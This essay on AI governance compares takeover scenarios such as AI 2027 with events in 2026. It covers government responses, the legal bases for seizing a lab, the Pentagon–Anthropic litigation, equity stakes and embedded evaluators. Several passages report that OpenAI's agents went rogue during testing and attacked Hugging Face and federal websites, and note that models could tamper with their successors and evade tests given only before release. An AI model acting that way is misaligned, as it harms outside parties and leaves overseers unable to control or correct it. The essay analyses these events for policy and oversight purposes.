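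Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. The act would let officials order a company to shut down a model that endangered human life or the economy, according to Lieu's office. Ryan promised hearings if the Democrats won the House in November.

California and the European Union, which the scenarios hardly mention, took the firmest steps. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times* (November 2026). By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they tested and contained their models. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as December. Since August the Commission has been able to restrict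 a model's access to the European market and fine its maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

| Who responded | What they did | Time after the news broke | Control over the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House | Monitored the incident | 2 days | None |
| Members of Congress | Proposed a power to shut down models | Days | None unless the bill passes |
| White House | Issued an order and an industry accord | 10 weeks | Cooperation preferred to regulation |
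| European Commission | Questioned the companies | Up to 12 weeks | Possible fines and limits on sales |
| California | Sued OpenAI | 17 weeks | Depends on the court |
| Officials in AI 2027 | Created the Oversight Committee | A few weeks at most | A vote on whether to keep using the model |

In AI 2027, the president and his advisers together learn of the danger, decide what to do and do it. In the actual events of 2026, each institution acted in its usual way: prosecutors sued, regulators sent questions and legislators drafted bills. These steps may eventually constrain OpenAI substantially, but none of them gave an official a place in the company's decisions about whether to keep running a model.

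In late July, OpenAI was pushing for the US government's approval to release its most powerful model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Officials could have asked for inspectors or a seat on a committee in return, much as the government in AI 2027 adds terms to OpenBrain's contract.

### Were the incidents too small?

Defenders of the warning-shot assumption can reply that nobody died. The agents hit a technology company, some websites and a data portal, and most voters probably noticed no effect on their lives. Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI for its help with the investigation. If it takes thousands of deaths to change politics, as one reader of the AI Futures Project's three-lab scenario guessed, we can't infer from the events of 2026 how a president would respond to a disaster such as the attack on banks or power supplies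 that AI executives are rehearsing for.

The reply is fair about disasters, but governments in the scenarios act without one. In AI 2027, the trigger is a leaked memo about a model that has not yet harmed anybody. In the three-lab scenario, Congress passes a law after four deaths in a hospital. The 2026 agents had attacked outside companies and tampered with federal websites, which is worse than anything in the memo. If a scare of that size were enough to prompt action, the White House should have done more than it did.

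AI 2027's officials have more reason to panic, because by October 2027 China is close behind and the suspect model is at the centre of America's most important defence project. The same memo might have had little effect a year earlier. But the public was not obviously calmer in 2026, judging by the *Wall Street Journal*'s September poll.

The administration had also shown in June that it could act fast. It issued its order to Anthropic more than five weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, in response to a flaw that people might exploit, not an attack by an AI. Foreign hackers using an American model are a familiar threat, and export controls are a familiar response. No existing plan fits as well when an American company's agents misbehave during a test. RAND's players had a similar difficulty in Robot Insurgency until they learned who was responsible.

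Critics from both parties blame the president's ties to the industry, Reuters reported in an article carried by The Jerusalem Post. His former adviser Steve Bannon called the relationship between the companies and government staff "too cozy". Technology companies and their executives gave more than $300 million to support Trump's 2024 campaign and an allied fund, and OpenAI's president and his wife gave the fund $25 million in 2025. Anthropic, by contrast, was already in a dispute with the Pentagon when the June order arrived. But the government had also made OpenAI hold back GPT-5.6, so favouritism cannot explain everything. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, had long argued that rules would slow American companies in the race with China, and an official who believed that would have been lenient with OpenAI even without donations.

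Smaller scares may still change policy as they accumulate. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, lists evidence of rogue behaviour by AI models among the reasons for the administration's change of course in June, along with Mythos's hacking skills. In January 2025 Trump had ordered officials to scrap his predecessor's rules for advanced AI. Seventeen months later he was asking companies to submit their models for review. Policy changed without a catastrophe, but the review was voluntary and the change took far longer than anything in AI 2027.

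Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that delay is likely because institutions tend to notice exponential trends too late to respond well. Their examples are the International Energy Agency, which underestimated the growth of solar power for more than a decade, and epidemiologists who dismissed Covid in early 2020 as less common than flu. Aschenbrenner uses Covid to argue the opposite. Both readings of Covid fit what happened, since governments reacted late and then moved quickly, after the virus had already spread.

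The faster the technology is moving, the more a late start matters. OpenAI traced the first signs of the behaviour to May, about two months before it was disclosed in July. By August 2027, OpenBrain's research is moving at 25 times the ordinary speed, so a two-month delay in disclosure would cover about four years of ordinary progress.

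## Could a government seize a leading lab?

Scenarios tend to call any strong government action against a lab a seizure or a nationalisation. But the government could order the lab to supply something, redirect its computing power, run the company, or take ownership of it, and a president would need a different legal power for each.

| Move | Likeliest American legal basis | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
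| Order the lab to supply something | Defense Production Act, Title I | May not cover a product the lab does not already sell |
| Redirect its computing power | Title I's power to allocate services and facilities | Does not transfer ownership |
| Run the company | Older laws on taking over plants | War, or refusal of a military order |
| Own the company | A new act of Congress | The government has to pay market value |

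### What the law allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, soon after the Korean War began. Title II of the original law let the president requisition equipment and factories in return for compensation, and would have been the obvious tool for seizing a lab. Congress let it lapse in 1953, along with the titles on wages and prices, labour disputes and credit. Titles I, III and VII survive, but most of their powers expire unless Congress renews them, as it has done dozens of times. The Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in February 2026, but a president in a later crisis could use the temporary powers only if they were still in force.

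Title I lets the president make a company accept a defence order and fill it before other orders. He can also allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. Anyone who wilfully disobeys risks a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, and the government can ask a court to enforce the order. The power does not cover employment contracts, so it cannot stop a lab's researchers from resigning.

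It is unclear whether the government could use Title I of the Defense Production Act to make a lab supply a model without its usual safeguards. The government could argue that the lab already sells models and that the safeguards are only a condition of sale. But the Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something the supplier does not supply. A lab could argue that a model retrained to stop refusing requests is a new product.

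Title III is mostly about money. The government can use it to lend to manufacturers, promise to buy their output and install equipment in their plants. Title VII protects companies from antitrust suits when they cooperate under an agreement that the government has approved, and it lets officials demand information from industry. In 2023 the Biden administration used the Act to make developers of powerful models report safety tests and large computing clusters, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*

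Emergency economic powers are of limited use against an American company. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat can block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. He might stop a lab from selling to China or freeze a foreign investor's shares. He can confiscate property only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreigners involved in them.

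Two older laws let the government run a plant. Under the Selective Service Act of 1948, the president can take one over if its owner refuses a compulsory order for articles that Congress has authorised for the armed forces. The other gives the president a similar power when the country is at war or about to be. Congress wrote both with factories in mind, and a lab would argue that neither covers a company whose product is software.

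To acquire a lab against its shareholders' wishes, the government would need eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use. Congress has to authorise the taking, and the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation", which normally means market value. The government might also owe compensation if it copied the model weights without buying the company. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property under the same clause, and a lab's weights are among its most valuable secrets.

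### Steel mills and a mail-order company

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman feared the army would run short of weapons and ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents stayed on and ran the mills for the government. The owners sued, and eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown v. Sawyer*. He returned the mills, and the workers went on strike for about seven weeks.

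Truman had relied on his general powers as president and commander in chief, not on a statute. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it. Justice Robert Jackson argued in a separate opinion, which courts still use, that a president has the most power when Congress has authorised his actions, less when it has been silent, and least when he defies its wishes.

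If a president took over a lab today, his lawyers would argue that Congress authorized it by giving him the power to allocate facilities under Title I of the Defense Production Act. The lab's lawyers would answer that Congress deliberately let the power to requisition lapse, so he lacks authority, as Truman did when he seized the steel mills in 1952. The lab's argument seems stronger if officials move in and replace the managers, but the government's seems stronger if it only demands computing time.

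The eight weeks the government held the steel mills before the ruling matter as much as the ruling itself. A court can return a steel mill in working order, but officials who had held a lab for eight weeks could have copied its model weights. A judge might order them to delete the copies but would have trouble checking that they had.

The wartime seizure of Montgomery Ward, a department store and mail-order company, shows how an owner can resist a government takeover. The company's chairman, Sewell Avery, defied the War Labor Board in a dispute over a union contract, so in April 1944 President Roosevelt had the government take over its Chicago operations. Avery refused to leave his office, and two soldiers carried him out. The government soon gave the business back, but the dispute continued, and in December the army seized stores and warehouses in several cities. It kept them until October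 1945.

Congress had by then authorised the seizure of plants that produced things needed for the war. A district judge ruled in January 1945 that a retailer did not qualify, and an appeals court reversed his ruling in June. The army held the buildings throughout, so the dispute made little practical difference until the war was nearly over. A lab would be harder to hold this way. Clerks can keep a warehouse running even if they dislike the officer in charge, but a lab depends on a few hundred researchers who could easily get jobs at other companies.

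### Giving rivals' data centres to one company

Without Title II, the Defense Production Act no longer authorises the backup plan in AI 2027, in which officials would take competitors' data centres for OpenBrain. The slowdown ending, in which the competitors sell OpenBrain their computing power, is closer to what the law permits.

The government could use OpenBrain's existing Pentagon contract to give it priority over its competitors for cloud computing, without transferring ownership of any buildings. The contract has the Pentagon's highest priority rating, which OpenBrain must pass on to the suppliers it needs to fill the order. Cloud companies would then have to serve OpenBrain before other customers, at their normal prices. If OpenBrain ordered enough computing capacity, its competitors would get only what was left.

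The rating covers only what OpenBrain needs for the Pentagon's order, so OpenBrain would have to present its main research effort as defence work. That would be easy to believe by late 2027 in the story. Redirecting so much computing power would also hurt the banks, hospitals and shops that rent the same machines. Title I lets the president control how a material is distributed in the civilian market only if he finds that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that he cannot otherwise meet defence needs without serious disruption. He could probably make that case for advanced chips during a race with China.

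A competitor that owns its data centres and trains its own models would still object that the government was closing its business rather than buying a service. It could ask a judge to suspend the order. Anthropic won such a suspension in March 2026, only 17 days after suing. The law makes redirection plausible, but the story's speed depends almost entirely on the owners' consent.

### What a buyout would cost

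OpenAI's annualised revenue is about $50 billion, and investors often value fast-growing companies at many times their revenue. At ten times revenue, OpenAI would cost $500 billion, and at 20 times it would cost $1 trillion, or roughly 3% of America's annual output. Borrowing the whole trillion at 4% would cost the government $40 billion a year in interest. Congress approved more than $1 trillion within a few weeks when Covid arrived, so the price alone would not rule out a purchase in an emergency.

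The government could find it harder to agree on a price with a lab's shareholders than to pay it. Shareholders would say that a company about to build superintelligence was worth far more than its last valuation. Officials would argue that much of the claimed value came only from the government's own need for the lab, which courts generally ignore when setting compensation. The government can take property first and let a court decide the amount later, so a dispute over the price need not delay a seizure.

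The government might also get less than it paid for. It would get the weights, the contracts and the leases, but employees could leave the next day. If the leading lab were Google DeepMind, officials would have to separate it from a much larger company whose search engine and cloud business use the same chips and models. Several American labs are only a month or two apart, so a trillion dollars might not buy a lasting lead.

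### The Pentagon against Anthropic

The US government came closest to commandeering a leading lab in February 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting and gave it a contract in July 2025. Throughout, Anthropic's terms forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

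In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

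Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until five o'clock on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

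The two threats contradict each other. One implies that Anthropic's product is essential to national security, and the other that Anthropic is a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier that might let an enemy sabotage a military system. Either threat would have put pressure on Anthropic, which may be all Hegseth wanted.

An order under the Act might have worked fairly well in the short run. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, so Anthropic's engineers would not have had to retrain anything. The company could neither enforce the restrictions by technical means nor see how the Pentagon was using Claude. An order would have worked less well for the next model, because the Pentagon would have depended on the goodwill of people it had just coerced.

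Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments that relied on them up to six months. He threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to the Associated Press' *Judge* (2026).

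Within about a week, the Treasury, the State Department, the health department and other agencies were cancelling or blocking Claude. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about doing business with it, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

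The negotiations continued anyway. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, the Pentagon's lead negotiator wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close". In April, the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Mythos, the company's most powerful product, while another part of the government was treating the company as a saboteur.

### Two courts, two answers

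Hegseth had used two different laws against Anthropic, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts. Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco suspended the penalties on 26 March and ruled them illegal on 27 August. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, in breach of the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She cited the threat to use the Defense Production Act as evidence that Hegseth did not think Claude was dangerous. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but said it could not organise a boycott.

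The appeals court in Washington was more deferential, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the money one company might lose against judges interfering with the supply of AI "during an active military conflict". At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao stressed how unpredictable AI models are, and Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

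The court ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from performing tasks the military considered necessary (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, according to Reuters (*US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

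The judges disagreed about how much a lack of trust can justify. Lin noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands, which left only the company's attitude as a reason for distrust. Katsas thought an opaque product from a supplier with strong views was reason enough to worry. If he is right, the Pentagon could exclude almost any lab that argues with it, since all advanced models are opaque. But the same fear is a reason not to seize a lab. If officials think a supplier that criticizes them but works willingly might tamper with a model, they have more reason to distrust engineers who are forced to work.

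Workers at other labs took Anthropic's side in court. In the San Francisco case, 38 employees of major AI companies said in a brief that the penalties would discourage experts from discussing AI's dangers openly. Lin cited the brief when she found that the government's actions would deter others from speaking. In the Washington case, OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity, 149 former judges, and a group of retired officers also filed briefs supporting Anthropic. The America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, says it filed the only outside brief there for the government. It argues that a company embedded in military systems cannot keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

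In AI 2027, OpenBrain's staff save their chief executive's job by protesting. In reality, briefs filed by employees in 2026 may have helped Anthropic in one court, but they did not stop OpenAI from taking the Pentagon's business.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). As of November the case was still open. The Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts, while Lin's ruling blocked the wider bans.

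| Event | Time after the penalties of 27 February |
|---|---|
| OpenAI makes a deal with the Pentagon | Hours |
| Many agencies stop using Claude | About a week |
| Lin suspends the penalties | 4 weeks |
| Lin rules them illegal | 26 weeks |
| Appeals court upholds one designation | 30 weeks |
| Pentagon due to have moved all its classified AI work elsewhere | About 31 weeks |

The last date comes from *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). If the Pentagon needed seven months to replace one supplier with others that were ready and willing, it would probably struggle to take over a lab in a few weeks. The president could announce a penalty in an afternoon. Courts reacted faster than they do in most scenarios, but they took seven months to issue two conflicting rulings.

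The dispute is strong evidence that an American government will use some kind of force against a leading lab. Hegseth was willing to threaten compulsion over two contract clauses, even though there had been no catastrophe or rogue AI. But he expelled the company instead of carrying out the threat, which was easier because OpenAI was available as a replacement the same day. In AI 2027, no other lab matches the leading one, so a president who expelled it would be giving up the best model in the world. Real officials in that position might find compulsion much more attractive than they did in February.

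Anthropic's resistance was also limited. It never withheld Claude from the Pentagon, and it offered to help with the handover. But a lab whose leaders believed that the government was about to misuse a superintelligence might delete the weights or move them abroad, and officials would have to plan for that before they tried to seize the lab.

### Control by smaller steps

Some analysts expect governments to get most of what they want without a seizure, through what they call "soft nationalization". The government leaves a lab in private hands and gradually takes over the decisions it cares about, in steps small enough to survive challenges in court and in Congress. It uses contracts, licences and rules about who may buy a model. It might also post inspectors in the building, ask for a seat on the board or require permission for the largest training runs.

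The Cairo Review describes how the United States government could come to seize a leading lab. The government first demands tests and incident reports to see what the labs are doing. Later it sets conditions for releasing dangerous models. In the third stage, labs do classified work in secure facilities and the state gets priority access to their chips and power. An outright takeover would become a serious option only if all these steps failed or a crisis intervened. Taking over a company quickly would raise awkward questions about compensation, liability, intellectual property and the constitution. Having the lab work like a defence contractor would raise far fewer.

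Much of what happened in 2026 fits this account. Officials got early access to new models through a voluntary review and used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models. Amazon's cloud division reportedly alerted officials to the flaw in Fable, one of the two, so companies that host models may also come to help control them. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project by 2028 requires a much bigger and faster change.

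The article lists four developments that could push Washington further:

- a model passes a widely recognised threshold of danger;
- officials lose sight of what a lab is doing;
- the armed forces come to depend on the models;
- China makes a breakthrough or finds a way round American controls.

The first two triggers have already happened in some form, with Mythos and with OpenAI's rogue agents. The government increased its control after Mythos but did little after the rogue agents, so these triggers do not automatically lead to a strong government response.

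The idea of soft nationalisation is also so broad that it is hard to disprove. Airlines and banks need licences and answer to inspectors, but few people would call them softly nationalised. A clearer test is whether officials can overrule a lab's chief executive on an important decision. By that test, officials had real control over the release of Fable but almost none over what labs do with models they keep in-house. The government's smaller powers over labs are also split among agencies. In the spring of 2026, the Pentagon was removing Claude while the NSA was adopting Mythos, which does not suggest that the state is steadily taking control.

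Scenarios commonly assume that China, by contrast, can take over its labs at will. An article in the Cairo Review calls this partly true but mostly misleading. Beijing can direct a private lab through licences, Communist Party channels, state purchasing and access to chips, so it seldom needs to own one. A takeover could also deprive labs of the talented engineers, commercial customers and open research they rely on. The article predicts that Beijing would try tighter licensing and direct instructions first, and would nationalise a lab only in exceptional conditions, such as a war over Taiwan or a vital company's refusal to follow orders. That makes the merger in AI 2027 less likely in peacetime, but in a crisis China could probably still take control faster than the United States.

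### The argument over nationalisation

By 2026, nationalisation had become a topic in US politics as well as in scenarios. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own a half stake in the large AI companies, and a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentioned "potential nationalization" as a response to superintelligence. Trump administration officials held early talks with companies about the government taking stakes in them by agreement.

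The journalist Spencer Ackerman makes the most radical case for seizure in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026). He argues that a few very rich men control what they themselves describe as a weapon of mass destruction, and he cites a senior researcher at Anthropic who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thinks that no private company should own the technology if such people are telling the truth, and that if they are exaggerating to attract investors, they are too dishonest to be trusted with it. Some readers thought he was proposing a bailout, because France had paid owners generously when it nationalised industries in the 1980s. He replied that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take over.

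Current law does not allow Ackerman's proposal, because the Fifth Amendment requires compensation and the Act no longer contains a power to requisition. Congress could pass a new law, but the government would still have to pay for the companies. The proposal is also politically difficult. Ackerman worries that AI companies are becoming part of the security state, yet the Act would put them under the president's direct control. In February 2026, the government wanted to remove limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that the company wanted to keep. Ackerman's proposal would need a way to make a state-owned lab accountable to the public as well as the White House.

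In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), policy analyst Adam Thierer opposes both outright government ownership and partial stakes. He argues that industries discover which ideas work through competition. Once the state is a part-owner, he says, officials have to decide which companies deserve support and which technical approaches to pursue, and they will tend to protect what they have chosen. He also fears for free speech. To address the risks and the worry that only a few people will profit, he prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

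The AI Futures Project's three-lab scenario partly supports Thierer, because if the labs had merged, officials could not have used one company's model to examine another's. But he relies on companies learning from their mistakes, and those mistakes sometimes harm others instead, as in the July attack on Hugging Face. General rules might have prevented that attack, though the United States had hardly any in force at the time.

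## Would a government and a lab agree to share control?

An agreement would spare a government most of the trouble of a seizure. A lab that consents does not sue, its researchers have less reason to resign, and the government does not have to persuade a judge that the Defense Production Act of 1950 covers a language model. But a lab can refuse, so officials have to win over its leaders with incentives or threats. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's leaders sign their contract because they want to stay on good terms with the president.

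### What each side can offer

| What is on offer | Who offers it | Its value as the lab's lead grows |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contracts | Government | Falls, since a lab with the best model has plenty of customers |
| Protection from foreign spies | Government | Rises, since there is more to steal |
| Electricity and building permits | Government | Stays high while the lab is short of computing power |
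| Protection from lawsuits | Government | Rises with the damage a model could do |
| Use of the best models | Lab | Rises, since no other supplier can match them |
| Staff who understand the models | Lab | Rises, then falls if AIs take over the research |
| Access for inspectors | Lab | Rises, since outsiders know less about what the lab has built |

Government contracts matter less to a lab than one might expect. The Pentagon contract at the centre of Anthropic's dispute was worth about $200 million, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that the company was valued at $965 billion by May, nearly 5,000 times as much. The Pentagon could hurt Anthropic far more by scaring off its other customers than by cancelling its own contract.

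Protection from lawsuits could be worth much more, especially to OpenAI, which California is now suing. Congress gave the nuclear industry similar protection in 1957. Companies were reluctant to build reactors because one accident could ruin them, so the Price-Anderson Act limited what they would have to pay. A president can't offer a lab that much on his own. Federal agencies can promise to cover some contractors' losses from unusually hazardous work, but overriding state law generally takes an act of Congress.

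A simple version of the bargaining model that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950 helps to explain what a longer lead does. Each side gets what it would have had without a deal, plus half of whatever the deal adds. Suppose that a lab and a government can together produce 100 units of value:

| Situation | Lab without a deal | Government without a deal | Lab with a deal | Government with a deal |
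|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other labs are close behind | 50 | 30 | 60 | 40 |
| The lab is far ahead | 50 | 10 | 70 | 30 |
| The lab is far ahead, but officials can block its sales | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 |

When other labs are close behind, the government can get 30 units of value by going to one of them instead. Once the leading lab is far ahead, the next-best model is worth only 10 units, so the government has to accept worse terms. If officials can block the lab's sales, the lab also has a poor alternative to a deal, and the two sides split the value evenly.

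The numbers are invented, but the government has had both kinds of leverage in 2026. In February, the Pentagon could be harsh with Anthropic because OpenAI was ready to replace it. In June, the Commerce Department used its power over sales by imposing export controls on two of Anthropic's models and then lifting them, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* notes.

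Blocking sales might put little pressure on a company whose AIs are speeding up its own research, since it might prefer to keep its best model in-house for a while. The company would still need electricity and help against spies. By then, officials might also be frightened enough to consider force, which Nash's model leaves out. A lab's leaders might therefore get their best terms while they are clearly ahead but before officials panic.

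### Seats, vetoes and shares

In reality, the US government is rarely as involved in a company's daily work as the Oversight Committee is in AI 2027, but some arrangements do give it a say within a private firm.

The most routine ones concern defence contractors with foreign owners. A company needs a security clearance to do classified work, and the Pentagon normally refuses one to a foreign-controlled firm unless the owner limits its own influence. Under a special security agreement, like the one for the American arm of Britain's BAE Systems, the owner keeps some board seats, but outside directors who are American citizens must outnumber its representatives. The Pentagon approves these directors, who acknowledge in writing that the government is relying on them to protect its secrets. Under a proxy agreement, which is stricter, approved American citizens cast the owner's votes, and the owner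 decides only a few large matters, such as whether to sell the business.

The Pentagon can reject a proposed director and can suspend the company's clearance if the agreement breaks down. It rarely publicises such decisions, so outsiders can't tell how often it uses either power. The directors are not officials and take no government orders on ordinary business. That could be an advantage for an AI lab, because they would be the only people involved who worked for neither the chief executive nor the president.

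US Steel gave the government a more direct veto. President Biden had blocked the company's sale to Nippon Steel of Japan, and President Trump allowed it in June 2025 in return for a "golden share", a single share with special rights. The president must agree before US Steel moves its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, sends production or jobs abroad, cuts the investment that Nippon promised or, with some exceptions, closes a plant. He can also appoint one director.

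The administration used this power about three months later. US Steel had decided to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned the chief executive to say the president would invoke the golden share, and the company reversed its decision, the *Wall Street Journal* reported.

The government has far less control over Intel, even though it owns far more of the company. In August 2025 it converted $8.9 billion in promised grants into a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker. It has no board seat or special right to information, and it has agreed to vote with Intel's directors on almost everything, so it has no veto. It can buy more shares cheaply if Intel gives up majority ownership of its factories, which discourages Intel from selling them but does not forbid it. The investment has done very well, with Intel's shares up nearly 400% by July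 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026).

So one golden share can give the state more control than owning a tenth of a company. A similar share in a lab could require the lab to get official consent before it starts a very large training run, moves its model weights, or keeps using a model that has failed a safety test. But the government would first have to give the lab a reason to accept. BAE wanted secret work, Nippon wanted permission for a takeover, and Intel wanted its grants. The nearest equivalent for a lab today is permission to release its next model, which officials can in practice withhold.

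A veto over a lab would also be harder to enforce than one over a steel company. Perhaps a dozen people know when a lab decides to leave a suspect model running over a weekend, whereas a steel plant's workers and their union know when it is about to close and will tell Washington.

### Offers of shares in 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders publicly proposed public ownership of AI companies on 2 June, when he announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. The bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI firms, payable in shares, according to Fortune (2026). The government would also get seats on their boards, according to Reuters' *Trump administration and Anthropic have not discussed the government taking a stake*.

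Three days later Trump told reporters on Air Force One that he liked the idea of a small public stake. In remarks quoted in Axios' *Trump* (2026), he said it "almost becomes a partnership with the American public", "would make 'em rich" and would make people like AI better. He did not mention inspectors, vetoes or safety in those remarks, so he seems to have had in mind sharing the profits rather than the decisions.

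OpenAI had been promoting the idea for longer than either politician. Sam Altman first pitched it to the administration in early 2025, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). OpenAI would donate the shares, so taxpayers would not have to pay for them. In early July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported an offer of 5%, on the understanding that other labs would give similar stakes. Tom's Hardware noted that no other lab had indicated it would do so, and the offer came days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win favour with the administration.

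If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, its gift would be worth $50 billion, or roughly $150 for each American. Sanders's office valued his fund at $7 trillion, enough to pay each person $1,000 a year. Those payments would total about $340 billion a year, or 5% of the fund. In *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, said he expected no normal dividends from AI firms for a very long time. Without dividends from the firms, a fund would have to sell some of its shares each year to pay the public, and the state would lose some of its votes with every sale.

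Anthropic has shown less interest in the government holding its shares. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company had held no talks with the administration about a stake, though The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake* reports that Anthropic itself declined to comment. In a June policy paper, Anthropic had supported the related idea of giving people capital accounts so they would benefit from AI's growth.

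Officials also disagreed about where to put the shares. According to Mueller, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted them in Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts for children, while Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. As of early July the talks were very preliminary. Axios reported that a transfer would probably need an act of Congress, because the law that allowed the Intel deal does not cover AI labs. Several Republican senators were sceptical, and executives at Microsoft and Meta had been unenthusiastic.

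Mueller suggests that the export controls on Anthropic could become a step towards a government stake in the company if Trump used threats instead of offers. That would be closer to a seizure than a bargain.

A stake might even make the government less willing to restrain a lab. Axios notes that officials deciding whether to limit a model's release would have a financial interest in the outcome. If a long pause cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, a 5% stake would lose $5 billion, which is small by federal standards. The political effect could be larger, because a president who ordered a pause would reduce the savings of millions of families before an election.

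### Evaluators inside the labs

While politicians discussed shares, the labs began to give outsiders access. In September several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The evaluators work for private organisations and have no vote, but they can see much of what an official on a joint committee would need to see.

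The case for having evaluators on site came partly from the attack on Hugging Face. Evaluators had usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour that led to the attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm inside the company long before release, for instance by tampering with its successor. The danger depends on the company's monitoring as well as on the model.

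METR had already tried a lighter version early in 2026, when it assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the assessment, in which METR had access to each company's most capable models and their written reasoning.

In October Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to its internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the company cannot veto their conclusions, but it can remove confidential information from what they publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It made the redactions in November, explaining that the material could help other AI developers move faster.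 METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers which of them rested on redacted evidence.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations and narrower terms. Apollo Research has six people there for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests. METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms that Apollo accepted:

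- OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.
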